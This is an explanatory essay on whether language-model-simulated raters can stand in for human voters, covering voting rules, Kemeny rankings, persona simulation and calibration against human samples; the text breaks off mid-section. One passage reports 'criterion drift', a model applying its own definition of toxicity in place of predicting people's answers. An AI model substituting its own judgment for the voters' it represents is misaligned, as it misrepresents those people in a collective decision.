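# Whether LLM-simulated raters can stand in for human voters in preference aggregation

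## Preference aggregation and simulated voters: the basic concepts

Preference aggregation combines many people's rankings or ratings into one collective ranking or choice. Elections, hiring committees, prize juries and companies that train AI systems on human judgements all do it. Large language models can now rank almost any list of options, and can do so while imitating a person described in the prompt. This raises the possibility of using a model's rankings in place of people's.

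A city with ten proposals for a disused rail yard could ask a thousand residents to rank them, which costs money and takes months. It could instead prompt a language model a thousand times, each time with the description of a different resident, and have the rankings the same day. A developer choosing among candidate principles for an AI system's behaviour has a similar choice between asking a thousand members of the public and prompting a model a thousand times. In either case, a voting rule then combines the thousand rankings into one. The question is when anyone can justifiably treat the simulated voters' combined ranking as a consensus of the people.

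### Ballots and rules

A ballot is what a voter submits, which may be a single name, a set of names, a list of grades or a full ranking. The list of ballots, one per voter, is the preference profile. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a collective decision, which may be a winner, several tied winners or a ranking of all the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls a rule anonymous if its result depends only on how many voters chose each ballot. Most familiar rules have this property, so they return the same result whether a given ballot came from a person or a model.

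The rule for two options is largely uncontroversial: the option that more voters prefer, called the pairwise majority, wins. Many rules exist for three or more options, and these five come up most often.

- Plurality: each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. On ranked ballots this amounts to counting first places.
- Approval voting: each voter marks every option that he or she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.
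- Borda count: on each ballot an option earns one point for every option below it. With ten proposals, first place is worth nine points and last place nothing.
- Copeland's rule: compare every pair of options by majority, then order the options by how many of these contests they win.
- Kemeny's rule: choose the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, summed over all voters.

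Voting rules can disagree badly on the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which plurality elects A, although 13 voters put A last. The Borda winner is B. Candidate C beats each of the others head to head, which makes C the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued that such a candidate should win. Copeland and Kemeny always put a Condorcet winner first if there is one, but plurality and Borda sometimes don't. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (Hamdan, 2026) applies six rules, including these four, to five rankings of five people and gets six different orders.

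Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy five modest-looking conditions at once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). The condition that familiar rules usually break is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how voters order those two. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young 1994) gives an example in which a hundred voters rank three serious options and Borda orders them b, a, c. Adding three weak options, each of which loses by majority to every serious one, changes Borda's order of the serious options to c, a, b. Whoever drafts the city's list of proposals could exploit this. Kemeny's rule is not fully immune, but it satisfies a weaker, local version of the condition, in which deleting options from the bottom or top of the collective ranking doesn't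 change the order of the rest.

It is less clear how often these problems arise in practice. Michael Regenwetter and his colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, analysed data from a variety of real elections and found perfect agreement among many rules that theorists regard as irreconcilable. That result is reassuring about human electorates, but it carries over to simulated ones only if their ballots vary as human ballots do.

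AI developers already aggregate preferences when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of model outputs, the developer fits a numerical reward to their comparisons, and the model learns to produce outputs with a high reward. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats this as an implicit election in which the voting rule is determined by the loss function, the formula that training minimises. When people disagree, the standard loss function behaves roughly like a Borda count. The paper constructs alternative loss functions that approximate the Copeland and Kemeny rules, so the developer in the opening example has a choice of voting rules even without simulated voters.

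### Kendall's tau and a worked Kemeny ranking

Kemeny's rule uses the Kendall distance, D, to measure how far apart two rankings are. D is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. ABC (A first, then B, then C) and ACB differ only on B against C, so D = 1. ABC and BCA differ on A against B and on A against C, so D = 2.

Distances are hard to compare between short lists and long ones, and so researchers often report Kendall's tau instead:

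tau = 1 − 2D/P

Here P is the number of pairs, which for m options is m(m − 1)/2. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings a tau of −1. For ABC and BCA, tau = 1 − 4/3, or about −0.33. Two rankings of the city's ten proposals that disagree on 5 of the 45 pairs have a tau of about 0.78, which seems high even though one of those five pairs could be the top two. For ties, *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) adds half a disagreement for every pair that at least one of the rankings leaves tied. Without this adjustment, a rule that declared everything tied would appear perfectly consistent with itself.

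Suppose nine voters rank three options. Four submit ABC, three submit BCA and two submit CAB. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, so no option is a Condorcet winner.

To find the Kemeny ranking, take each of the six possible orders and count the voters who disagree with it on each pair.

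| Order | Disagree on A and B | Disagree on A and C | Disagree on B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| BCA | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| BAC | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| CAB | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| ACB | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| CBA | 6 | 4 | 7 | 17 |

ABC has the lowest total and wins, although five of the nine voters prefer C to A. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities, and ABC contradicts the narrowest. Young shows that when the majorities among three options form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking always contradicts the narrowest one.

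The other rules give different results for the same nine ballots. Plurality elects A with four first places. Borda gives A and B ten points each and C seven, so A and B tie for first. Under Copeland, all three options tie with one pairwise win each. Approval voting would elect B if every voter approved of their top two options. Anyone who reports that simulated and human voters "reached the same result" therefore has to specify the voting rule.

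The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny results can all be computed from the three tallies (6 to 3, 7 to 2, 5 to 4) without the profile itself, which becomes important once predictions replace ballots. Different profiles can produce the same tallies.

Checking the six possible orders of three options takes a minute, but six options have 720 orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two quintillion. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. This means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every possible profile as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A computer can still try every order for a list as short as the city's.

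### Two readings of a vote

The value of a collective ranking depends on what voters were trying to do when they voted. Condorcet assumed that some option really is best for society and that voters try to identify it but make mistakes. On this assumption, a vote is a noisy report of the correct ranking. Young illustrates this with three policies against crime: more police, longer sentences, and training for former convicts. The voters all want the largest fall in crime per dollar and disagree only about which policy delivers it.

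On this reading, Kemeny's rule gives a statistical estimate of the correct order. Assume that each voter judges any pair of options correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the judgements are independent. The nine ballots above contain 27 pairwise judgements. If ABC is the correct order, 17 of them are right and 10 are wrong, so the probability of these ballots is proportional to p¹⁷(1 − p)¹⁰. If BCA is correct, it is proportional to p¹⁵(1 − p)¹². With p at 0.6, the ballots are 2.25 times as probable under ABC as under BCA. Fewer disagreements always mean a higher probability, so the Kemeny ranking is the one under which the observed ballots are most likely, which statisticians call the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) adds that Borda sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option.

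A vote can also be a claim that the voter makes on the decision. A resident who wants a playground on the rail yard and a neighbour who wants a market can disagree without either being mistaken. Each is entitled to a say, and the rule should find a fair compromise between them. Kemeny's rule suits this reading too. John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959, treated the ballots as data points and asked which ranking best represents them. The rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, which is their median. Young prefers the median to the mean, which minimises squared distances and so gives extreme ballots more influence. In one of his examples, 21 of 41 voters submit the ranking abc, but the mean is bac.

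The arithmetic is the same under both readings, so nobody can tell from the output which one applies. This is convenient in an ordinary election, but it causes trouble when a model replaces the voters, because substitution means something different under each reading.

If votes are noisy reports of a correct order, a simulated rater can help estimate that order without resembling any human voter. A model that judged crime policy better than the residents do would be a better voter, and it could deserve extra weight. Young calculates that a central banker who is right 90 percent of the time should have about 5.4 times the votes of one who is right 60 percent of the time. Raters need to be independent as well as accurate, and a thousand copies of one model may not be very independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided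 that the voters are better than chance and err independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if their votes are perfectly correlated, the majority is no more reliable than a small number of independent individuals. A thousand prompts to one model might therefore contain little more information than a handful. If the model is worse than chance on some question, adding copies whose remaining errors are independent makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

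If votes are claims, good judgement about the rail yard is irrelevant. A model that ranks the market first for the resident who wants a playground has misrepresented her, even if a market would be sensible. Giving some voters 5.4 times the weight of others also looks unjust, although it was good statistics under the other reading. A simulated ballot is at best a forecast of the claim she would make. Researchers need to specify whether it predicts her true order or the ballot she would actually cast, because voters sometimes submit a different order when they expect a better outcome from it.

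Real decisions often mix the two. There is a correct answer to which proposal would drain storm water best, but probably not to whether the neighbourhood needs a playground more than a market. For the developer's principles, reading ballots as claims seems the safer default. Berker and colleagues warn that assuming a true order behind the ballots may be fundamentally mistaken where people have legitimate differences of opinion, and they give the example of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values.

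### How to make a simulated rater

A language model takes a text and assigns probabilities to what could come next. Researchers can get a ballot from it by prompting it to rank the options, to score each option so that the scores can be sorted, or to compare the options two at a time. Pairwise questions are simple, but the answers may not form a ranking. A ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. A model may instead put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Researchers must then resolve this cycle before they can use the ballot with a voting rule that requires rankings.

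The bigger choice is how to make the model represent voters. The crudest option is to give it only the question, with no description of a person. Running it a thousand times is then closer to asking one unusual voter a thousand times than to holding an election, because every answer is drawn from the same distribution and the answers differ only through random sampling.

More commonly, the designer supplies a persona, a description of the person the model should imitate. A demographic persona might describe a 62-year-old retired bus driver who rents a flat near the rail yard and votes for a particular party. The city could draw such descriptions from census data so that the simulated population has the right mix of ages and incomes. The model then fills in the opinions from patterns in its training text. Two residents with the same description get the same persona even if they disagree about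 everything. The realistic aim here is distributional fidelity, which means that the simulated answers, taken across the whole group, have the same spread and shape as the human ones.

A persona can instead contain a person's own earlier answers, such as survey responses, an interview transcript or comments at a previous consultation. The aim can then be individual fidelity, meaning that each simulated rater answers as the person it represents would. But the city must first find that person and ask them many questions, which reduces the savings that made simulation attractive.

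Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which neither kind of persona does. The developer continues the model's training on real human answers, each paired with the question and usually a description of the person who answered, until the model's answers move closer to the human ones. The developer hopes that what the model learns will carry over to questions that nobody in the training data answered. Fine-tuning and personas are easy to combine.

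The model, fine-tuned or not, can also predict the distribution of a group's answers directly, without simulating individual voters. It might predict, for example, that 62 percent of tenants would prefer the playground to the market. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny each require only 45 such percentages for the whole city, one for each pair of the ten proposals. The city could therefore publish a Kemeny ranking without any voter, human or simulated, having ranked the proposals. If the percentages are accurate, this ranking is the same one that a real vote would have produced.

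There are three main views on whether simulated ballots can replace human ones. On the most permissive view, simulated ballots need only produce the same collective result as human ones (an outcome match). A more cautious view is that simulated ratings are acceptable only alongside a human reference sample, a set of human ratings on some of the same items that is used to check or correct the simulated ratings. The strictest view is that a simulated ballot cannot count as a vote, however accurate it is, because nobody cast it.

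## The view that it is enough to reproduce the collective result

A voting rule discards most of the information on the ballots. Plurality uses only first choices, and even Kemeny's rule needs only the pairwise tallies. On the permissive view, a stand-in for the voters therefore only has to be right about the information the rule uses.

Suppose a model simulates the nine voters whose Kemeny ranking was ABC, and it mistakes one of the ABC voters for a BCA voter and one of the BCA voters for an ABC voter. It gets two of the nine people wrong, but the number of ballots of each kind is unchanged, so every anonymous rule returns the same result. Many errors that don't cancel are harmless too. If 62 percent of residents prefer the playground to the market and a model predicts 55 percent, the playground still wins. On this view, requiring each simulated resident to be accurate demands more precision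 than the election result depends on.

The city turned to simulation to avoid holding the human vote, so it can't check whether the simulated result matches the one voters would have produced. It has to rely on evidence from other cases, and it needs a definition of "match" that a single lucky agreement wouldn't satisfy.

### Equivalence in payoffs

The most careful definition comes from Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind study *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They start with a social choice function, which maps the participants' preferences to an outcome. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so a real procedure, called a decision mechanism, has to work from what people do. At each step, the mechanism takes the current state (everything that has happened so far) and the participants' actions and produces the next state,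 possibly with some randomness. The last state is the outcome. An ordinary election has one step, and a negotiation has many. Each participant has a behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and receives a payoff from the outcome.

Models could replace some or all of the participants. Jarrett and colleagues define three ways in which the models could be equivalent to the people they replace.

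- Same behaviour in every state: whatever has happened so far, the models take each action with the same probability as the people would. Such models are clones.
- Same effect at each step: pick any mechanism from a given class, and any way of assigning values to states and actions from another given class. The expected value one step later is the same with the models as with the people.
- Same expected payoff at the end: run the whole process under any mechanism in the class, and each participant can expect the same payoff as before.

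Clones always have the same effect at each step. Models with the same effect at each step produce the same expected payoffs, provided that the class of value assignments includes the intermediate values that the calculation generates. Payoff equivalence is therefore the loosest condition.

This view accepts more models as stand-ins than a step-by-step comparison does, because the comparison also counts differences that don't affect the outcome. Suppose every remark in a debate has a content and a style, and the mechanism and the payoffs depend only on content. A model that reproduces a person's content but always writes in one fixed style gives everyone the same expected payoff as the person would. It can still fail the step-by-step comparison, because one permissible way of assigning values awards a point whenever the style differs from the fixed one, which the person sometimes earns and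 the model never does. Similarly, under plurality, the order in which a ballot ranks the options below first place is style, since it doesn't affect the result.

This is why Jarrett and colleagues call cloning too strong a test. They also call it too weak, although it is the strictest of the three conditions and an exact clone would pass them all. Real models are only approximately right, and a small deviation early in a discussion changes what everyone responds to later. A model can therefore score well at predicting single remarks while its final results move further from the real ones.

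Their own measure is the largest gap in expected payoffs between the human and the simulated process:

gap = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(outcome) with people], E[Q(outcome) with models])

Here τ is a mechanism from the class, Q assigns payoffs to outcomes, E is the expected value and L is the distance between the two sets of payoffs. They call this quantity representativity, although a lower value means a better representative.

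The example of the nine voters shows why the measure takes the worst case across rules. Suppose a model returns nine identical ABC ballots. The Kemeny ranking is ABC and the plurality winner is A, as with the human ballots. But A now wins outright under Borda, where it had tied with B, and under Copeland, where all three options had tied. Under approval voting, if everyone approves of their top two, A and B tie, whereas B had won alone. A test that used only Kemeny's rule would have accepted these ballots even though they contain no disagreement. An average over many rules could also hide the failures. To use simulated voters to choose between rules, the match needs to hold for all of those rules. A city that has already chosen Kemeny's rule can test that rule alone, but the test won't show whether the simulated voters match the human ones under any other rule.

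### Stand-ins in a mediated debate

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on debates among people in the United Kingdom. Groups of three to five considered a divisive political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a mediator, a language model with 70 billion parameters, drafted a consensus statement from these. The participants critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. Participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques. The data covered 1,662 episodes and 2,290 people. The researchers set aside 330 episodes for testing, with no person or question shared between these and the rest of the data.

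The models replaced people only at the critique stage. Each model received the question, the draft, the participant's opinion on that question, and the opinions and critiques the participant had written on other questions. It therefore did not have to predict the participant's position. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on human critiques, then compared their output with critiques from the same models without fine-tuning and with the participants' real critiques.

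One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The critique generated by the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model included both points. The one from the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model only expressed agreement with the draft, and the one from the larger model without fine-tuning questioned whether there should be a tax at all. Across the test set, fine-tuning raised the probability that the models assigned to the real critiques. Models did much worse when given the basic information and a demographic profile than when given the basic information and the person's other opinions and critiques. Adding the profile to those opinions and critiques made little difference.

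The researchers then replaced either one participant's critique or the whole group's with simulated ones and had the mediator revise the draft again. Critiques from the models without fine-tuning significantly lowered the participants' estimated payoffs, while those from the fine-tuned models lowered them little or not at all. The researchers also used a much larger language model to compare the new consensus statements with the originals. On this measure, the weakest model fell 13 percent short of the ceiling when one critique was simulated and 30 percent short when all of them were. Jarrett and colleagues think the first gap is small because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques.

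If they are right, the finding is a problem for the permissive view. When a mediator disregards a lone dissenter, a model that misrepresents that dissenter still scores well because its errors don't affect the result. A matching outcome may mean that the model is accurate, or only that the procedure gives individuals little influence.

The experiment also doesn't meet the definition, because it used one mediator and reported average gaps rather than the worst case over a class of mechanisms. The payoffs came from a model that predicts how much each participant would agree with a statement. The researchers compared simulated critiques with human ones, but no participant rated the statements that resulted from the simulated critiques. They acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test. They also describe their models as tools for simulation and reject them as substitutes for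 human accountability in decisions, so they don't hold the permissive view themselves.

### A model against a handful of annotators

Each of those models stood in for one person. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that models that estimate a group's totals directly can do so better than a few human annotators, including annotators who belong to that group.

Their target is the share of a group, such as women in the United States, that would call an online comment toxic. Researchers can ask group members for their own ratings and take the average. They can also ask someone, human or model, to estimate the share. When they average k such estimates, the expected squared error is

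error = b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

where b is the bias (the average amount by which the estimates miss the true share), V is the variance of a single estimate and c is the correlation between the errors of two estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. People's estimates vary a lot, so one or two of them are unreliable. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its error is mostly bias.

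The model is the better estimator whenever its total error is lower. For example, a randomly chosen group member's yes or no is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the percentage of the group that would say yes, and its expected squared error equals the variance of opinion within the group. A model does better if its squared bias plus its variance is smaller than that.

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 comments. They calculated the true share for each comment from about 54 direct ratings for women and for men, and about 15 for non-binary people. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single human estimate. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

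Three to five ratings is a low standard for an election. If 62 percent of a group would answer yes, an estimate from k direct answers has an expected squared error of 0.62 × 0.38/k. The typical error is then 28 percentage points for three answers, 22 for five and about 1.5 for a thousand. Errors of 22 or 28 points can easily make a majority look like a minority. The finding is a good reason for a developer to prefer a model to three annotators, but not for the city to prefer one to a thousand residents.

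According to Amin and colleagues, the model is most likely to outperform human raters when the group is broad and varied, when few human answers are available, or when the available people don't belong to the group. Its advantage shrinks for rare and narrowly defined groups. On a second dataset, of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, all 16 models' errors grew as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models improved as the target narrowed from Generation Z to less-educated young men.

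The models were worse at predicting how groups differ. For each comment, the researchers compared the actual difference between men's and non-binary people's ratings with the difference predicted by members of the two groups and by the models. The group members' predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual differences, while those of three models had correlations below 0.08. A model that predicts what people generally dislike can get average ratings roughly right even if it predicts group differences poorly.

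Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes made its predictions less accurate. Given a comment that insulted all men, one model reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42 percent of them would find it toxic. The actual figure was 89 percent. Amin and colleagues call it criterion drift when a model applies a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people will answer. In a vote, such a model would substitute its own judgment for the voters'.

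This approach requires an accurate average for the group, but not a persona for each voter. Amin and colleagues checked such averages against people's, but only for toxicity and safety, and they warn against extending the result to politics or cultural values without new validation.

### Filling out a small sample in Brazil

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, examines political preferences using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. During the campaign, the website Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of policy proposals, mostly from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The study used 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people over 67 proposals. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo use "augmented democracy" to mean a system in which software agents help citizens express preferences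 on many separate policies, whereas an election offers them only a few parties.

They fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each choice came with a short persona giving the participant's age group, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. Llama 2 was right 77 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

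The more important comparison is with what Gudiño and colleagues call the bundle rule, which predicts that a liberal always chooses the proposal from Lula's programme and a conservative the one from Bolsonaro's. They compared each model with this rule in four situations, one for each combination of voter and programme, and the models were more accurate in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When liberals chose a Lula proposal, the bundle rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model at least 80 percent. The three exceptions all involved liberals who chose a Bolsonaro proposal. The models were also right in 65 to 77 percent of cases when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction, so they had clearly learned something beyond party lines.

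All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates better than other participants, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Errors that fall more heavily on one side are less likely to cancel in the total. Some predictions also depended on which proposal came first in the prompt.

Gudiño and colleagues measured the collective result by each proposal's win rate, the fraction of its pairings in which people chose it. Win rate is related to the Borda count but works with incomplete ballots. They fine-tuned a model on a small random sample of participants and used it to predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants. They then combined the sample's real choices with the predicted ones and measured how closely the resulting win rates correlated with those of all 267 people. With a 5 percent sample, or about 13 people, adding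 the predictions raised R² (the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) from about 0.30 to about 0.75. With a 25 percent sample, it raised R² by 0.07 to 0.10. For comparison, the win rates from two separate human samples of 53 people had an R² of 0.72 with each other.

This is good evidence for the main intuition behind the permissive view, because it shows that models that get roughly a quarter to a third of individual choices wrong can still improve an estimate of what the group wants. It is weaker evidence that models can replace human voters. The models learned from a random sample of the people whose preferences they helped to estimate, and those people were volunteers on a website, whose views may differ from those of Brazilians in general. Even with an R² of 0.75, the wrong proposal could easily finish first. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models are not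 ready for use in a full system of augmented democracy.

### Delegates for absent voters

A more modest proposal keeps the human voters and fills in only for those who are absent. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) considers a group, such as a committee, that votes repeatedly under a rule designed to give each faction its share of wins over time.

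One such rule, Perpetual Consensus, keeps a running weight for each voter. Every voter's weight rises by one in each round, and the voters who approved the winning option then equally share a deduction equal to the number of voters. If 10 of 20 voters approved the winner, each of them loses two and ends the round one lower, while the others end it one higher. An absent voter who is counted as approving nothing never has weight deducted, and so returns with an inflated weight.

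Shah and colleagues propose giving each absent voter an artificial delegate that votes only on that person's behalf. The delegate is a form of logistic regression, not a language model. It estimates from the person's past ballots how much they care about features such as cost and feasibility, then approves the options that score highly enough. They tested the idea on 20 simulated voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Absences generally made influence less equal and lengthened the longest run of rounds in which a voter got nothing they had approved. With delegates, both measures were typically close to their values under full turnout. They remained fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, and at very high rates of absence the delegates had too few ballots to learn from.

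The proposal aims for a fair collective result, but it still needs each delegate to represent its own voter accurately. Swapping two people's ballots doesn't change the result of a single anonymous election, but here it would charge the wrong person and distort later rounds. The test included no real people, so it gives little idea of whether delegates could represent them accurately. The simulated voters had stable preferences and chose by a weighted sum of features plus noise. The delegates fit a formula of the same kind, so the test probably overstates their accuracy.

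The test of outcomes was also lenient. Shah and colleagues count a round as a success if the delegates' result matches either the result under full turnout or the result without the absent voters, so a delegate that never changed the result would get a perfect score. Still, delegates have an advantage over mass simulation, because a committee member could agree to the arrangement beforehand and, on returning, check how the delegate voted and object.

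### Simulated electorates for testing rules and policies

The permissive view is easiest to accept when no decision depends on the result. Researchers who design voting rules need preference profiles to test them on, and human rankings of long lists of written statements are scarce. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules pick a statement that a divided population could accept. It uses ChatGPT to write statements on various topics and to supply the preferences of different personas over them.

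Chooi and colleagues use a standard for common ground that gives every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size. Given a large pool of possible statements, a coalition of 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70 percent of the pool to it. In general, a coalition with a share s of the voters must prefer more than 1 − s of the pool. They add an allowance, ε, which makes blocking harder by raising this threshold to 1 − s + ε. The smallest ε at which no coalition can block a statement measures how divisive the statement is, and zero is the ideal.

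In the experiment, each rule had access to only a small subset of the personas and statements. The researchers' sampling method found statements with a small ε. Plurality and Schulze's rule, which like Kemeny's always elects a Condorcet winner, sometimes chose statements with a large ε. Language models that wrote a new common-ground statement also did well, but they did significantly worse than the sampling method when they were poorly tuned to the population.

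Some of these claims don't depend on the personas. The guarantee for the sampling method is a theorem that holds for any set of voters. One example is enough to show that Schulze's rule can choose a divisive statement, and Chooi and colleagues construct one by hand. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements, which the voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze's rule elects it. But the measurements of how often this happens do depend on the personas, because ChatGPT supplied the preferences. Those frequencies carry over to people only if the personas disagree with one another as people do.

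Chooi and colleagues also describe the Habermas machine, a system in which simulated ballots have a limited part in a real decision. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented it in 2024, and its debates supplied the data for the British study of simulated critiques. The machine generates 16 statements, a model predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and Schulze's rule selects a winner from the predicted rankings. The human members then make the final choice by ranking four winners selected this way. They can reject a bad finalist, but they can't choose a good statement that the predicted rankings eliminated.

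A city could explore policies in the same way. Before consulting anyone about the rail yard, it could ask simulated residents which of the ten proposals were likely to meet strong opposition, or what they would think of a market with less parking. The personas could get the overall level of support wrong and still be useful, as long as they reacted to changes in a proposal as residents would. That they would react this way is still a claim about people, and good predictions of how residents vote in national elections would be weak evidence for it.

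## The view that simulated ratings need a human sample beside them

On the more cautious view, simulated ratings are usable only if they are checked against the ratings of some of the people they are meant to predict. They are cheap to collect but have an unknown bias, like readings from an uncalibrated scale. An analyst can measure that bias by collecting human ratings on some of the same items, and then correct the remaining simulated ratings for it.

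Most of the work behind this view is about ranking AI systems. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two chatbots' answers to a question and vote for the better one. Researchers use these votes to rank chatbots, much as an election ranks candidates. Collecting the votes is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a strong language model pick the better answer instead.

### Correcting a model's average

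The main tool is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and his colleagues introduced in 2023. The analyst has the model rate many items and averages its ratings. People then rate a small random sample of the same kind of items, and the model rates these too. On the shared items, the analyst works out how far the human average is from the model's, and adds that gap to the model's average on the large set:

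corrected estimate = model's average on the large set + (human average − model's average on the shared items)

Suppose a model judge compares answers from chatbots A and B on 10,000 questions and picks A's answer 62 percent of the time. On another 400 questions, which people also judged, the model picks A's answer 61 percent of the time and people pick it 52 percent of the time. The model overstates A's support by 9 points on those 400, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 questions is 62 − 9 = 53 percent.

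How precise this figure is depends on how often the model and the human voter agree about the same comparison. If they disagree on a share d of the shared comparisons, the squared standard error is

0.62 × 0.38/10,000 + (d − 0.09²)/400

Nearly all of the error comes from the part divided by 400, because the gap is estimated from only 400 comparisons. With 75 percent agreement (d = 0.25), the standard error is about 2.5 points, no better than with the 400 human votes alone. With 90 percent agreement it is about 1.6 points, which would take roughly 985 human votes to match without the model. Raising the number of model ratings from 10,000 to a million would only reduce it to 1.5.

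Even with 90 percent agreement, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 56 percent, so the analyst can't be quite sure that most people prefer A. The uncorrected figure of 62 percent has a standard error of only half a point, but it estimates how often the model picks A rather than the share of people who prefer it.

The analyst can also give the model's ratings less weight. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) multiply them by a number λ between 0 and 1, both in the large set and on the shared items. Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human votes. In the example with 75 percent agreement, a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 52.5 percent with a standard error of about 2.2 points, roughly what 530 human votes alone would give. A mediocre judge therefore helps a little if the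 analyst doesn't rely on it too heavily.

A poor model makes the method's estimate less certain but doesn't bias it in either direction. However, the shared items must be a random sample, and the human raters must represent the people whose preferences matter. If the city asked only residents who attend planning meetings, the correction would move the simulated result towards their opinions. The method also corrects only the average. A model could overstate tenants' support for the playground and understate homeowners' support, so a city that wanted reliable figures for both groups would need a human sample from each.

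### From one percentage to a ranking

Chatbot rankings involve many such percentages at once. Chatzi and colleagues rank chatbots by win rate, the probability that a person prefers a chatbot's answer to that of another chatbot picked at random. They use the human sample to correct the model judge's estimate of every win rate, then calculate a region that contains all the true win rates with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The order of two chatbots is settled only if one has a higher win rate than the other everywhere in that region.

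Each chatbot then gets a rank-set, the range of positions that the settled pairs allow. Among 12 chatbots, one that is clearly worse than two others and clearly better than five could be anywhere from third to seventh. In large samples, the probability that every rank-set contains its chatbot's true position is at least the chosen level, however biased the judge is.

The researchers tested this on 14,947 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one human vote, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus judge the same answers. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 6,336 comparisons and ranked 12 chatbots. The baseline ranking used a human vote on every comparison. When GPT-4 judged alone, the most likely position differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 chatbots, including the top two. Correcting GPT-4's judgments with human votes on 990 of the comparisons reduced this to 3. GPT-4 alone also produced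 narrower rank-sets, so its ranking looked more certain even though it was further from the human one.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus improved on the results from the 990 human votes alone, but GPT-3.5 did not. All three models are old, and newer ones may agree with people more often. An analyst who uses this method can measure that agreement with the human sample.

The city could apply the same correction to the simulated ratings of its rail yard proposals. If 400 randomly chosen residents ranked all ten proposals, each ballot would help correct all 45 pairwise percentages, and Kemeny's rule could then use the corrected figures. Pairs near 50 percent would remain uncertain, and the city would have to report several possible rankings if those pairs affected the order. The 400 ballots would already be a respectable poll on their own, so simulation would be worth adding only if the model agreed with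 individual residents often enough to make the result more precise.

### Passing as one annotator

Prediction-powered inference keeps the human ratings in the final estimate. Researchers can also use a human sample to test the model first and, if it passes, let it rate the remaining items alone. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents such a test for replacing annotators, the people who label texts or images for research. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items they have labelled.

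1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana, and use the others' labels as the standard.
2. On each item, score how well Ana's label matches the others' labels, and how well the model's label does.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana scores at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's share, because human labels cost more. If the model's share is significantly larger than what remains, the model wins against Ana.
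5. Repeat this for every annotator, adjusting for the number of tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators that the model beats, and the model passes with a winning rate of at least 0.5.

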